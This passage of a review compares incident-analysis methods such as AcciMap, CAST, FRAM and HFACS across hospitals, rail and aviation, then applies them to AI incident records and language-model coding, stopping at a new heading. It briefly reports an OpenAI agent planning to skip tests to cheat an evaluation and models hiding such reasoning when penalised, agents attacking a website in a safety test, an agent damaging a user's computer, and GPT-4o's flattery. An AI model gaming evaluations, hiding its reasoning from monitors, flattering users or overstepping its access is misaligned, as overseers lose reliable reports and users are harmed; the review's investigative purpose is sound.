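People account for two of the four classifications, or 50 percent, but both factors involve a person. In the real study, 923 factors produced 1,458 classifications. If no factor had more than one classification at the level of people, 677 of the 923 factors, or 73 percent, involved a person. The true share could be lower, because a factor could be classified twice at that level, as both poor communication within a team and a mistake by a member of staff.

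The 47 percent figure is also a poor measure of blame, because this level includes the patient's own medical condition, and its largest group, with 317 classifications, concerned the care team, including how its members communicated. Thirty-two investigations named factors only at the level of people, which is a clearer sign of a narrow search.

Recommendations followed a similar pattern. Bowditch and colleagues graded them by how much they relied on people changing their behaviour. Training staff counts as weak, reviewing a policy as medium, and changing the equipment or software so that the error is harder to make as strong. One strong recommendation was to alter the electronic record so that only a sufficiently senior doctor could authorise changes to the criteria for calling emergency help.

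| Strength | Classifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 82 | 6% |
| Medium | 665 | 51% |
| Weak | 560 | 43% |
| Not really a recommendation | 7 | 1% |

These are shares of 1,314 classifications, not of the 1,006 recommendations. A recommendation to redesign a form and train staff to use it would count as both strong and weak. Weak measures can be useful alongside stronger ones, so it is more worrying that only 61 of the 300 investigations made any strong recommendation.

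The study has two weaknesses that matter here. Each report's factors and recommendations were coded by only one researcher, and although the team met weekly to settle unclear cases, it published no measure of agreement for this coding. Earlier tests of similar schemes suggest that another team would get somewhat different percentages. The sample also excluded legally protected investigations in Queensland and those of high public interest in Victoria, which may have been among the more thorough.

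The study also cannot show that AcciMap would have done better, because four cases are too few for a comparison. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which human factors experts analysing aviation incidents found 15 or 16 factors in each, about five times as many as these health services did. But the experts differed from the hospital investigators in training, evidence and the kind of incident they studied, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

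Hospital investigators also work under constraints that a new method would not remove. They often rely on interviews and documents and seldom observe the work or simulate the incident. Clinicians dominate many of the teams, and many lack training in human factors. Managers with tight budgets can find it hard to endorse expensive recommendations, and investigators sometimes feel pressure not to propose changes beyond their own health service. An investigator under these constraints could leave the government level of an AcciMap blank.

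### One insulin overdose analysed in two ways

Canham and colleagues (2018) made a fairer comparison by applying a simple method, root cause analysis, and a systemic one, based on STAMP, to the same insulin overdose, which followed a prescribing error. Wiig, Braithwaite and Clay-Williams (2020), in *It's time to step it up*, report that the root cause analysis led mostly to preventive measures aimed at individuals, while the STAMP-based analysis focused more on the design of the system and the organisations involved. They conclude that the systemic analysis gave a richer understanding of the overdose.

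According to the review by Hulme and colleagues, the STAMP analysis identified 14 flaws: six in control, four in feedback and four in what people believed about the situation. The analysis was based on an official report by England's National Patient Safety Agency, so it drew more out of existing evidence and did not uncover new events. That is still useful to a hospital, because whether it retrains a doctor or redesigns a prescribing system depends on how it interprets the evidence.

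We can't settle the general question from one overdose, though, because a careful root cause analysis can also cover the design of the system. Wiig and colleagues cite a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most of the solutions were training, changes to a process or reminders of existing policy. They also mention strict deadlines and a lack of safety expertise in the teams. A hospital that gave the same team more time and a safety scientist might get much of the benefit of another method while keeping root cause analysis.

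Leveson, who developed CAST, has made the strongest claims for it in healthcare. *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events* (Leveson, Samost and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a more powerful alternative to the chain-of-event models behind root cause analysis, and illustrates it with a set of heart surgery cases at a large medical centre. Leveson also supervised O'Neil's MIT thesis, *Application of CAST to hospital adverse events* (2014). Demonstrations by a method's developer and her students can show that it works in hospitals when experts use it, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary hospital staff would get the same results, especially as Igene's Scottish teams produced such different AcciMaps of a single case.

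### The Grayrigg derailment

The best comparison from rail concerns a train that derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England on 23 February 2007. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. Britain's independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch traced the derailment to a set of points, the movable rails that divert a train from one track to another. Bars that held the rails the right distance apart had failed one after another over several weeks.

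Five days before the crash, a local manager forgot to inspect the points. He had volunteered to combine a routine check of the track with his own supervisory inspection, partly because staff were short and access to the track was limited. His colleagues did not notice the omission at the next day's review meeting, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. Network Rail, the company responsible for the track, also did not fully understand how to maintain points of this design.

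Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the official report using AcciMap, STAMP (following the steps of CAST) and a version of the Swiss cheese model developed by Australia's transport investigators. Underwood did the Swiss cheese and STAMP analyses, and Waterson drew the AcciMap. They then checked each other's results.

| | Swiss cheese model | AcciMap | STAMP |
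|---|---|---|---|
| Result | One chart of events, conditions and safety measures | One chart of decisions and their consequences | Several documents, including a control structure |
| Missing feedback to managers | Not on the chart | Not on the chart | In the control structure and the analysis of each part |
| What the official report left unanswered | Why the organisational and regulatory problems existed | Whether national government contributed | Whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had increased the risk |
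| Time needed | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | The longest |

All three analyses covered the front line, Network Rail's management and the regulator. The Swiss cheese chart, for example, traced many of the inadequate safety measures to Network Rail's approach to managing maintenance. This is strong evidence that investigators using the Swiss cheese model can look beyond the worker who made the mistake. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the model is still a viable choice, particularly for investigators who need to finish quickly and explain their results to others.

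STAMP's advantage was that it required the analyst to describe the feedback that each part of the system received. This highlighted that the signalling system couldn't detect the failure of the points, and that maintenance teams had no training on the correct gap between the rails. An investigator could have put either problem on an AcciMap, but that method wouldn't have prompted them to look for it. An analyst could add Svedung and Rasmussen's other diagrams, which show who is responsible for what and how information flows, to an AcciMap, but Underwood and Waterson estimate that this would take about as long as using STAMP.

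None of the three analyses added a new cause to the official findings, because their only evidence was the official report. They did, however, reveal gaps in that report. Waterson had to leave the government level of his AcciMap empty because the report contained nothing to put there. If the investigators had drawn the map during their inquiry, the empty level might have led them to ask how government funding or policy had affected maintenance, though they might have found nothing worth reporting. A systemic method is probably most useful during an inquiry, while someone can still collect the missing evidence.

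### HFACS counts from the railways

HFACS analysts in rail have mainly studied groups of incidents. Lv and colleagues find that these studies often emphasise supervision and coordination more than aviation studies do, because railways have centralised control. In a study included in the 2019 review, Madigan and colleagues analysed 74 minor incidents from seven British train companies, such as trains passing a signal at danger or failing to stop, and identified 228 factors, or 3.1 per incident. Baysari and colleagues had used the same 19 categories on 23 reports from Australian safety authorities and identified 215 factors, or 9.3 per incident.

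The British reports came from train companies and covered minor incidents, whereas the Australian reports came from government bodies and covered events as serious as collisions and derailments. The coders may also have divided causes differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Australian railways had three times as many problems, but it does suggest that counts from different kinds of report shouldn't be added together.

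### What aviation counts add, and what they leave out

HFACS coders classify only what investigators have already written, so they contribute by showing how often a cause recurs. For example, Shappell and colleagues found that rule-breaking in poor visibility recurred on American commuter flights.

Aviation studies can also reveal causes outside the cockpit. Lv and colleagues report that researchers studying aircraft maintenance often found organisational and supervisory failures behind mechanics' errors. In air traffic control, Gao and colleagues used HFACS with a second technique to arrange 17 human factors into five layers, which gives some idea of how the factors affect each other as well as how common they are.

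Hulme and colleagues found that a poor organisational climate was a factor in 8.9 percent of accidents across all sectors, with a difference of 19.4 percentage points between aviation and the other sectors. They don't state which was higher, but the aviation studies must have recorded a poor climate less often. Aviation supplied 63 percent of the accidents, so if its rate had been the higher one, it would have been at least 19.4 percent, and the overall figure would have been at least 12 percent.

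Of the 2,813 aviation accidents, 1,020 come from a single American study, whose coders used short database records that seldom covered company management in depth. The figure may therefore depend more on how Americans record air accidents than on how airlines are run, although airlines may also have had better safety cultures than mines or shipping companies.

### A helicopter, a failed landing signal and a runway collision

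In the only aviation study in the review that used CAST, Kontogiannis and Malakis analysed the crash of a Greek air ambulance helicopter into the sea, which killed five people. They identified 33 flaws, of which only 11 were failures of control or feedback. Another 12 concerned the context in which people worked, seven concerned mistaken beliefs about the situation, and three concerned coordination. To find the organisational breakdowns behind these flaws, they combined CAST with a model of how organisations stay viable, apparently because CAST alone had not explained the breakdowns as fully as they wanted. Their evidence again came from the official report.

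Herrera and Woltjer compared FRAM with STEP (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting), a sequential method that sets out what each person or machine did and when. They applied both to a less serious event in Norway in 2004, when an aircraft had to repeat its approach after a failure involving the glide path, the radio signal that guides a descending aircraft to the runway. For FRAM, they identified 19 functions but analysed only nine, over a period of 50 seconds. Hulme and colleagues note that Herrera and Woltjer did not explain why they chose this period.

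Underwood and Waterson cite this comparison as one of several suggesting that systemic methods give a deeper understanding of how a system's changing behaviour contributes to accidents. That seems plausible for the 50 seconds. A timeline can show that the crew acted after the signal failed, while a FRAM model can also show which other functions their response depended on. But such a short period leaves out maintenance, training and equipment design, so on this evidence FRAM added depth about how tasks interacted, not about the role of organisations. Herrera and Woltjer also took their data from the official report, so they had little independent evidence of how crews normally handled the approach.

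A later FRAM study by Patriarca and colleagues examined a runway collision in Los Angeles that killed 35 people. They used personal testimonies and the NTSB's report to build a model with 57 functions and 245 links between them. They then used a matrix to find which functions had the most connections and could spread the most variation. Official investigators would not normally produce such a ranking, which could help an airport decide what to monitor. But its accuracy depends on the model, because dividing one function into three would change the number of connections even if nothing at the airport had changed.

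In a separate FRAM study of a British train that passed a signal at danger, Patriarca and colleagues identified 95 functions. They did not discuss how to dampen the harmful variations, which a railway would most need to know, so the model's size did not make it more useful for prevention.

### Do low counts reflect the accidents or the records?

When researchers find few organisational causes, either organisations seldom contributed to the incidents or nobody recorded that they did. Several kinds of evidence suggest that under-recording is at least part of the explanation.

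The AcciMap studies in the 2019 review used very different kinds of records. The table shows how many factors the analysts placed on the two highest levels, government and regulatory bodies.

| Event | Main record | Factors | On the top two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of BSE ("mad cow disease") in the UK | Public inquiry | 46 | 23 (50%) |
| Collision of a train and a lorry in Victoria, Australia | Rail safety investigation | 36 | 11 (31%) |
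| Black Saturday bushfires, Victoria | Royal commission | 71 | 14 (20%) |
| Grayrigg derailment | Rail safety investigation | 56 | 1 (2%) |
| 226 incidents in Australian outdoor activities | Reports by the organisations involved | 56 | 1 (2%) |
| Vehicle rollover on an Australian beach | Coroner's inquest | 20 | 0 |

Analysts found many high-level causes when they had a public inquiry or royal commission to work from, and almost none when they relied on reports from the organisations involved. An outdoor centre, for example, can describe its own staffing and equipment, but it probably knows little about why a government department wrote a rule as it did.

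The type of event also affects what an analysis finds. Food safety depends heavily on national regulation, so government decisions probably contributed more to the spread of BSE than to a car overturning on a beach. Governments also tend to set up wide inquiries when people already suspect that the authorities were at fault. Analyses of the two rail accidents gave very different results even though both records came from rail safety investigators, so knowing who wrote a report isn't enough to predict what an analyst will find in it.

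HFACS studies of aviation allow a similar comparison. All four studies below used 18 or 19 categories.

| Accidents | Source | Number | Categories found per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| American airline and commuter flights | Government databases | 1,020 | 2.2 |
| Australian general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) | Insurance claims | 169 | 2.4 |
| Taiwan's air force | Air force accident narratives | 523 | 3.4 |
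| Civil aviation in Taiwan | Investigation reports by the Aviation Safety Council | 41 | 8.0 |

Coders found more than three times as many kinds of cause in the Taiwanese civil investigation reports as in insurance claims. This is consistent with the record limiting how many kinds coders can find, because an insurer needs to know whether to pay and has little reason to study an airline's management. But private pilots also have fewer managers and supervisors who could have contributed, so some of the difference comes from the accidents themselves.

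The American databases produced the lowest count in the table, even though much of their information came from the NTSB, an independent investigator with an excellent reputation. The NTSB can't investigate every minor accident as thoroughly as it investigated the Tempe crash. The depth of the individual record seems to matter more than which organisation wrote it.

*Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital committees that review incidents, provides more direct evidence. Most of the committees' 91 analysis reports used a method that defines seven areas in which to look for underlying causes. Investigators searched all seven areas in only 21 of the reports. They looked for organisational causes in 70 percent of their analyses but for patient-related causes in only 33 percent. Patient-related causes would look rare in a count of causes across these reports, partly because investigators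 had not looked for them in most analyses.

Some of the pattern would remain even with perfect records, because an accident usually involves one national government, a few regulators, and a long series of physical events and individual actions. In the Grayrigg AcciMap, 31 of the 56 factors are on the level for physical processes and people's actions, largely because Waterson recorded the gradual failure of the points step by step. Network Rail's approach to maintenance could have made all those steps more likely and still count as a single factor. The number of factors on a level is therefore a bad measure of how much that level contributed.

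The evidence supports the suspicion that low counts of organisational causes often reflect thin records, but it doesn't show how many such causes a full investigation would have found. To learn that, researchers would have to take a random sample of briefly reported incidents, investigate them again with full access, and compare the two sets of causes.

### Why the best transport records are so useful

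Bowditch and colleagues recommend that healthcare learn from aviation, shipping and rail, and from the permanent, independent bodies that now investigate healthcare in England and Norway. One advantage of independence is that investigators can follow a problem across several organisations and face less pressure from the managers whose decisions they examine. At Grayrigg, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined the work of maintenance staff, their managers and the regulator's inspectors. A hospital team would find it much harder to criticise its own regulator or the executives who approve its budget.

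Permanent bodies can also employ full-time investigators and train them properly. In the Australian hospitals, most investigators were clinicians with other jobs. Bowditch and colleagues therefore want investigation to become a profession, with human factors experts leading the teams or at least taking part. Wong and Pawlicki recommend something similar for radiotherapy, and add that organisations with the resources should link front-line mistakes to wider causes.

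Investigators need legal powers because the most important evidence is often held by a company that it could harm. The NTSB, for example, can issue subpoenas. At Grayrigg, investigators discovered that a maintenance record was false. According to the record, a manager had checked the points five days before the crash and found nothing wrong. Anyone with only that record would have looked for a sudden failure or a careless inspector, and missed the shortage of staff and track access that led to the combined inspection.

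Recorders provide evidence that doesn't depend on witnesses' memory or willingness to cooperate. Airliners carry devices that store flight data and cockpit sound, and the Uber car's logs and cabin video provided similar evidence about the Tempe crash. But because these devices record what happens at the front line, they make causes there easier to find than managers' decisions. They don't record why a company cut its crews, so investigators still need emails, minutes and interviews.

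Protected reporting covers events that never become accidents. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Someone who nearly caused an accident can therefore explain how it happened with less fear of losing a licence. Because the reports are voluntary, they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

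Legal protection limits what others can learn from an investigation if it also keeps the findings secret. Bowditch and colleagues had to leave out legally protected Queensland investigations, so neither they nor other hospitals could learn from those investigations through the study. The Grayrigg report was public, so Underwood and Waterson could analyse it in three ways without help from Network Rail, but they could not tell what had been omitted to keep it readable or to protect personal and commercial information.

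An organisation that can't offer all of these conditions may still have useful records of ordinary work. Lv and colleagues report that some recent railway studies apply HFACS to safety inspections, which staff carry out whether or not anything has gone wrong. Analysts can use them to look for weak supervision before an accident happens, and to check whether a problem that appears in accident reports is just as common on days without accidents.

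## Which methods today's AI incident records can support

Most of the rail, air and hospital analyses began with a finished investigation, which few AI incidents get. Anyone applying AcciMap, CAST, FRAM or HFACS to AI incidents therefore has to work out what evidence each method needs and whether existing records contain it.

### What each method needs

Researchers have compared the methods several times, mostly by trying them and judging the results. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, found significant differences between AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP, and recommended a modified AcciMap with failure categories specific to the industry. Underwood and Waterson found that STAMP explicitly requires more data than AcciMap, because the analyst has to describe the parts of the system and how they were connected as well as what went wrong. The table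 combines these comparisons with what the analyst has to do for each method and the training people received in published studies.

| | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM | HFACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evidence of decisions at every level, up to government | The same, plus who was responsible for what and who reported to whom | Procedures, to compare with real practice | A finished investigation that names human and organisational causes |
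| Interviews | Helpful for finding out what led to a decision | Close to essential, because the analyst has to explain why each action seemed reasonable | Essential, preferably with observation | None by the coder, who relies on the investigator's |
| Knowledge of normal work | Helpful | Needed to judge what feedback people usually got | Essential | Needed for a few categories, such as routine violation |
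| Technical logs | Needed for the last events before the harm | Needed for what software and operators knew at each moment | Needed from uneventful days as well | Not needed if the investigator has used them |
| Analyst's time | About half as long as CAST for the Grayrigg derailment | Longest of the methods tried on Grayrigg | Long if the analyst has to observe the work | Short for each incident, once coders are trained |
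| Training in published studies | One hour for the Scottish hospital teams | Part of about six hours on three methods | No comparable figure | About two days |

HFACS is quick to apply only when someone has already investigated the incident thoroughly, because the coder can then classify the causes given in the report. With only three newspaper articles, the coder has to leave most of the 19 categories empty or guess at them.

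Even a good accident report can lack the detail CAST needs. Underwood and Waterson had a comprehensive official report on the Grayrigg derailment, but its writers had summarised many senior decisions as Network Rail's management arrangements. Underwood and Waterson had to merge the company's higher levels into one component called "management", and they also found it hard to decide which level of the AcciMap some decisions belonged to. Analysts of AI incidents should expect the same problem, and to have to treat "the developer" as a single component.

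Each method also tends to miss certain things. Stanton and colleagues point out that an AcciMap highlights decisions more than the influences behind them, that environmental factors are harder to fit into CAST, and that FRAM doesn't consider government and regulators. More evidence would help an AcciMap show those influences, but the other two gaps come largely from the methods themselves.

### Three kinds of record

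News-based records are the most common. An entry typically gives a short description, the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed and links to press reports. According to Ezell and colleagues, public databases usually lack sensitive information, such as an AI agent's written reasoning, because contributions are voluntary.

The coding of these records is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes has been applied to every incident. The scheme that Walsh and Schulker used to select their 100 incidents covered only part of the database. A search by category therefore misses any uncoded incidents.

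A bigger problem is which events get into a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Because the losses multiply, if half the events involving one kind of harm pass each filter, only one in 64 gets in. If four in five pass each filter for another, equally common kind, about one in four gets in, and the database will contain about 17 times as many incidents of the second kind.

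Mengesha and colleagues expect a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates to pass these filters easily. They expect the filters to exclude a case in which a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, no victim can afford to sue and no journalist notices. The contents of the AI Incident Database also depend on who submits reports. When they counted, 123 named people had supplied 84 percent of the submissions, and most seemed to submit articles they happened to read.

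Developers' own disclosures are the second kind of record, and they can contain technical evidence that outsiders would not otherwise get. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suggested that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but had together caused the flattery. OpenAI offered this explanation only as a hypothesis, but outsiders could not easily have proposed it.

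The developer decides what to publish and when, and it can disclose only what it has noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Harm to people a company has no dealings with is probably even harder for it to detect.

The third kind is an independent investigation with inside access, like the one into the Tempe crash. Its evidence goes well beyond the final report. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* has 16 pages on the car's automation alone. Such an investigation also leads officials to put their positions in writing. NHTSA (2020), for example, is the federal road safety regulator's formal response to the NTSB's recommendations. An analyst can use a letter like this to fill the regulatory level of an AcciMap. But these investigations are rare and slow. The NTSB took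 20 months to adopt its final report on Tempe.

### One crash in two records

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* describes the Tempe crash in one sentence, as an Uber vehicle in autonomous mode striking and killing a pedestrian. The entry names Uber as the alleged developer and deployer and Elaine Herzberg as a person harmed, and it has 25 press reports attached. The table compares the entry's own text with the NTSB's final report.

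| AcciMap level | Database entry | NTSB report |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Nothing | Arizona required no application or permit |
| Regulatory bodies | Nothing | Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary |
| Company management | Uber's name | No safety department or formal safety plan |
| Technical and operational management | Nothing | The smaller crew, the unwatched cabin video and the disabled Volvo brakes |
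| Driving | The pedestrian, but not the operator | When the operator looked away and when she took the wheel |
| Equipment and surroundings | A car in autonomous mode | The software's changing classifications, its braking limits and the street lighting |

The difference is just as large for a control structure.

| Part of the control structure | Database entry | NTSB report |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Uber and the car's software | Arizona, the federal regulator, Uber's managers and engineers, the operator and the software |
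| Control actions | None | Several, including the crew cut and the restrictions on automatic braking |
| Feedback | None | Video that managers rarely watched, and an alert that came too late |
| Process models | None | The software's from its logs, the operator's only by inference |

An analyst who relied on the entry's text couldn't blame the operator, because the text doesn't mention her. The 25 attached reports would help a lot, since their headlines, listed in the AI Incident Database, cover the software, legal liability and the operator's life afterwards. One headline, that the AI "had no clue about jaywalkers", matches an NTSB finding.

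Some of the best press coverage drew on the official investigation. Nearly 20 months after the crash, Fortune (2019) used the NTSB's findings to report that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The Tempe entry is therefore an unusually favourable example of a news-based record. For a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, there may be no investigation for journalists to report on.

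Journalists found some things on their own, such as the Arizona governor's encouragement of Uber. The best AcciMap of the crash would use both kinds of record and mark which kind each fact came from.

The entry's labels under an MIT scheme include "post-deployment", although the car was a developmental vehicle on a test drive. The label is defensible because the car was on a public road, but anyone using these labels to count test failures would miss one of the best-known cases.

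### Four methods on an early record

In their early study of Tempe, Stanton and colleagues completed all four analyses using thin evidence, but each analysis had different errors or shortcomings.

Their AcciMap had entries on all eight levels but included the mistake about street lighting. Their CAST analysis also found failures at every level, which they concluded were mainly failures of control rather than feedback. The final report, however, describes important failures of feedback, such as supervisors rarely reviewing the cabin video. Outsiders seldom know which information never reached a company's managers, even though they can often see what the company did.

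One HFACS analysis put Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour by drivers in the category for failing to correct a known problem. Shappell and Wiegmann limit that category to problems supervisors know about, and a company that failed to identify the behaviour presumably didn't know about it. The analysis also classed the operator's alleged phone use as a routine violation, meaning one that management tolerates, before anyone had established whether Uber's managers tolerated it.

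Their FRAM model has 13 functions, seven of which did not work as needed for safe operation. All seven concern the pedestrian, the car or the driver. Without evidence from uneventful drives, the analysts could not tell which of the seven were ordinary variations, so the result is close to a list of failures.

An analyst can fill in every box of a diagram from a few articles, so a finished diagram doesn't show that the record was good enough. A reader who sees only the diagram may not notice how much of it is inference.

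### What developers disclose about their models and agents

A developer can disclose a technical change without explaining the decision behind it. In September 2024, Anthropic updated the system prompt of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling it never to call news from after its training cutoff unverified or a rumour. Ezell and colleagues could only suggest that Anthropic did this because the model's earlier answers may have confused users. In the Grok case, xAI did identify a cause, a change to the system prompt that directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. To use CAST, an analyst would also need to know who could change the prompt and who had to approve the change.

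An agent's written reasoning can be valuable evidence in an incident investigation. Ezell and colleagues describe research by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Someone who saw only the finished code might have missed this. But the research also found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. An investigator who infers motives from an agent's written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained that reasoning.

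If investigators obtained the full logs of a safety test in which AI agents attacked an outside website, they could draw the lower part of a control structure, showing what the agents were trying to do, what information they had and which constraint failed. To complete the upper part, they would need to know who judged the test environment secure, who was watching the test and who had the authority to stop it. Those answers are more likely to be in approvals, risk assessments and staff messages than in the agents' logs.

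Logs may be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues warn that AI agents' memory systems may not support incident investigation well enough, and that multi-agent systems pose particular problems. A company that deploys a model may also be unable to monitor all user inputs.

Even complete logs might not explain why a model acted as it did, since OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about GPT-4o's behaviour. An investigator using CAST could still make progress by examining who decided to release the update and what tests they relied on, because those people can be asked for their reasons.

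Users can sometimes fill gaps in a developer's account. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, about an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An analyst can use a post like this to establish the harm and the agent's access, but would also need the developer's account to establish what the developer knew about the risk.

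### Why news counts cannot give rates

A rate requires the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities for them to happen. News-based records supply neither. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things multiplied together:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, the cause may be wider use of AI, more dangerous systems, or more interest from journalists. The count alone can't separate these explanations.

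Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of the total number of people using the main chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm | 2.4 million | 4 million |
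| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |

The number of entries rose almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold and their share of all conversations fell by nearly half. Someone looking only at the entries would have concluded that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous to talk to.

Many of the entries were duplicates or general stories about the problem. After Mengesha and colleagues removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Some of the duplication occurs because the OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit months after a death can appear as a new event.

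Their estimates are uncertain because they had to assume that users of other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT users and that those chatbots responded similarly. When they allowed for errors in the inputs, they estimated a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10 percent probability that harm per conversation had risen, and a 32 percent probability that the evidence was too weak to classify.

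Dividing the news count by how often people use a system would not be enough, because the share of harmful events that reach the database would still be unknown. Mengesha and colleagues correctly argue that a stable bias cancels out when the same source is compared over time. But in this example, the number of entries per estimated harmful conversation rose nearly sixfold in one year, so the bias was not stable and would not cancel out.

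Some other sources can be used to calculate rates. Mengesha and colleagues treat vehicle crash filings as a direct measure of harm, and an analyst who also knows how many miles the cars drove can work out crashes per mile. Developers could supply similar figures for chatbots. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But Mengesha and colleagues found that Google had released no equivalent figure for its chatbot Gemini by May 2026.

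### Matching the method to the record

The choice of method should depend on both the record and the purpose. The table gives a suggested match.

| Record | Explaining one event | Finding patterns | Choosing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based | A timeline, with a provisional AcciMap for serious cases | Fixed categories for the harm, the sector and the type of system, with causes left undetermined unless there is evidence | Questions to put to the company or regulator |
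| Developer's disclosure | The agent framework from Ezell and colleagues for technical causes, then a partial CAST | Technical categories, within one developer's cases | CAST, for the controls that the disclosure covers |
| Independent investigation with inside access | CAST if people explained their decisions, and AcciMap to show the role of government | HFACS for human and organisational causes, or AcciMap with categories made for AI | CAST or AcciMap, with FRAM if investigators also studied ordinary work |

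News-based records are good enough for counting kinds of reported harm, because journalists usually establish who was hurt and roughly what the system was for. They are poor for counting causes, because if database editors assign HFACS categories from press reports, the totals will mostly reflect the editors' assumptions about companies.

For analysing disclosures, a partial CAST has an advantage over a partial AcciMap. Drawing the control structure shows the analyst where feedback is missing and which decisions are unexplained, and the analyst can then ask the developer specific questions about them. In an AcciMap, a missing factor usually leaves no visible gap unless a whole level is empty.

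FRAM is the hardest method for outsiders to justify, but a developer could use it on its own work. A company that runs thousands of agents has logs of runs in which nothing went wrong and can watch its staff review the agents' output. It could also share a summary of normal variation with investigators after an incident.

These methods might take less work with repeated use. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the higher levels of a system may not change much from one road collision to the next, but say researchers should check this. If the same is true of AI companies, analysts could reuse one well-researched account of how a developer approves evaluations and monitors its agents when analysing many of its incidents. They would only have to establish what was different each time.

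### The case for working with thin records

Some people would object that this is too cautious, because most AI incidents will never get an official investigation, and an analyst who insists on one will usually do no systemic analysis at all. Readers will then be left with whatever explanation the first news reports emphasised, often a careless user or a faulty model. A provisional AcciMap would at least show them that managers and regulators may have contributed.

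The early analysis of Tempe supports this objection. Stanton and colleagues produced 21 recommendations from their limited record, including permits for road tests, a second driver, a comprehensive risk analysis and leaving the car's own safety systems on. The NTSB later identified problems in all four areas. Uber could have started on these changes more than a year before the final report.

None of the 21 recommendations was to have managers review the cabin video or to correct the software that discarded an object's past positions. Experts could work out the more general measures from what they already knew about safety, but they needed inside evidence to recommend specific ones like these.

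Walsh and Schulker's CAST analysis of the patient-selection model also counts in favour, since it produced useful recommendations from a database entry. But that entry had unusually strong evidence about the central failure, because a research study had already compared patients' scores with how sick they were.

Provisional analysis is therefore worth doing for serious incidents, as long as it mainly produces questions and low-cost precautions. A second driver was a sensible precaution whether or not the crew cut caused the crash. The same map would be much weaker grounds for dismissing a manager or adding a case to a national count of supervision failures. Analysts should keep provisional causes out of such counts until somebody confirms them.

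Someone also has to correct the map when better evidence appears, such as the NTSB's description of the street lighting at Tempe. For most AI incidents, that evidence will have to come from a later disclosure, a court document or a former employee, and it will help only if the database's editors can attach it to the original analysis.

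## Language models as analysts of incident records

Keeping analyses up to date takes trained people, and there are far more AI incidents than people to analyse them. De Morais, Strohm and colleagues report in *Cognition and Computation in Decision-Making* that experienced aviation investigators took more than an hour each to code a single incident narrative. At that rate, one person working full time would need about ten years to code the OECD monitor's roughly 18,100 entries. Volunteers and researchers have covered far fewer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 of the database's incidents then had labels from its main scheme for classifying harm.

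Some researchers therefore propose using language models for this work, to pick out contributory factors, assign categories, or draft an AcciMap or a control structure. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) describes an early attempt, a four-week project that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. The project aimed to combine the causes of many incidents to help people decide which risks to tackle first. The combined results are useful for this only if the individual inferences are accurate enough.

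### ChatGPT and a windscreen failure

Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 to analyse the 1990 accident to British Airways flight 5390, in which a cockpit windscreen blew out because maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. They gave the model nine steps of CAST as prompts and checked its answers against the official report. They accepted one answer unchanged, revised or added to seven, and drew the control structure themselves.

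The model's own attempts at a control structure were poor. The first covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. The second, after further prompting, included the airline's quality control and the aviation authority but left out air traffic control. The third put air traffic control under the flight crew, reversing who directs whom. The model also gave a part number that didn't match the official report.

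The answer the reviewers accepted unchanged was a list of 13 safety constraints, and even that is doubtful. It includes items such as "periodic refresher training", which is a measure, not a constraint in Leveson's sense, so human review doesn't catch every error. A better constraint would be that an aircraft must never fly with a windscreen its bolts can't hold.

The model's written account for the AcciMap needed no correction, but its diagrams stayed superficial even after feedback. Fowler and colleagues reported no score and had no comparison group, so their study shows what kinds of mistake an old model made but can't be used to estimate how often a current model would make them.

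### Coding accidents with HFACS

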